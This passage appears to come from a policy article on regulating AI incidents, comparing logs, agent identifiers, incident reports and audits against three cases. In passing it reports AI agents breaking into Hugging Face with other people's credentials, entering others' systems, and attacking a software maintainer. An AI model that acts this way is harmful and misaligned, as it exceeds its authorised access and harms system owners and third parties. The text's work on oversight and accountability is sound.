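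On October 9, 2026, the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and said it would not accept late reports or evasion of responsibility, according to Stanciuc. The instruction is broader than the state laws because it applies even without a death or near-catastrophe. It is also much weaker, because it is not a statute and a victim could not sue a company for ignoring it.

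The measures would have helped in very different cases:

| Measure | Hugging Face break-in | Attack on the software maintainer | Teenager's death after chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the agent cannot edit | Would have shown more reliably what each agent did | Could have settled whether the operator ordered the post | Little change, because conversation logs already exist |
| Agent identifiers | Little help, because the agents used other people's credentials | Would have revealed the operator to a court | No help, because the developer is known |
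| 72-hour incident reports | Could have proved what OpenAI knew before the attack | No help, because the harm was too small | Little help, because most such deaths fall outside the definition |
| Yearly independent audits | Might have exposed weak test procedures | No help, because the operator was anonymous | Little help, unless the audit covered safeguards for minors |

An audit can miss a problem that develops over a few weeks, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to soften criticism. Still, unpaid outside investigators produced the best evidence about the agents' behavior at Hugging Face. A law could require developers to give such investigators access after every serious incident.

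Incident reports filed with a government may not reach the victims. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so an injured company would usually have to sue before it could demand a copy. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, but that duty falls on the company that suffered the break-in. A developer that discovers its agent has entered someone else's systems should have to keep the logs and promptly tell the owner, because the owner may not have noticed the intrusion, as the first companies Anthropic contacted had not.
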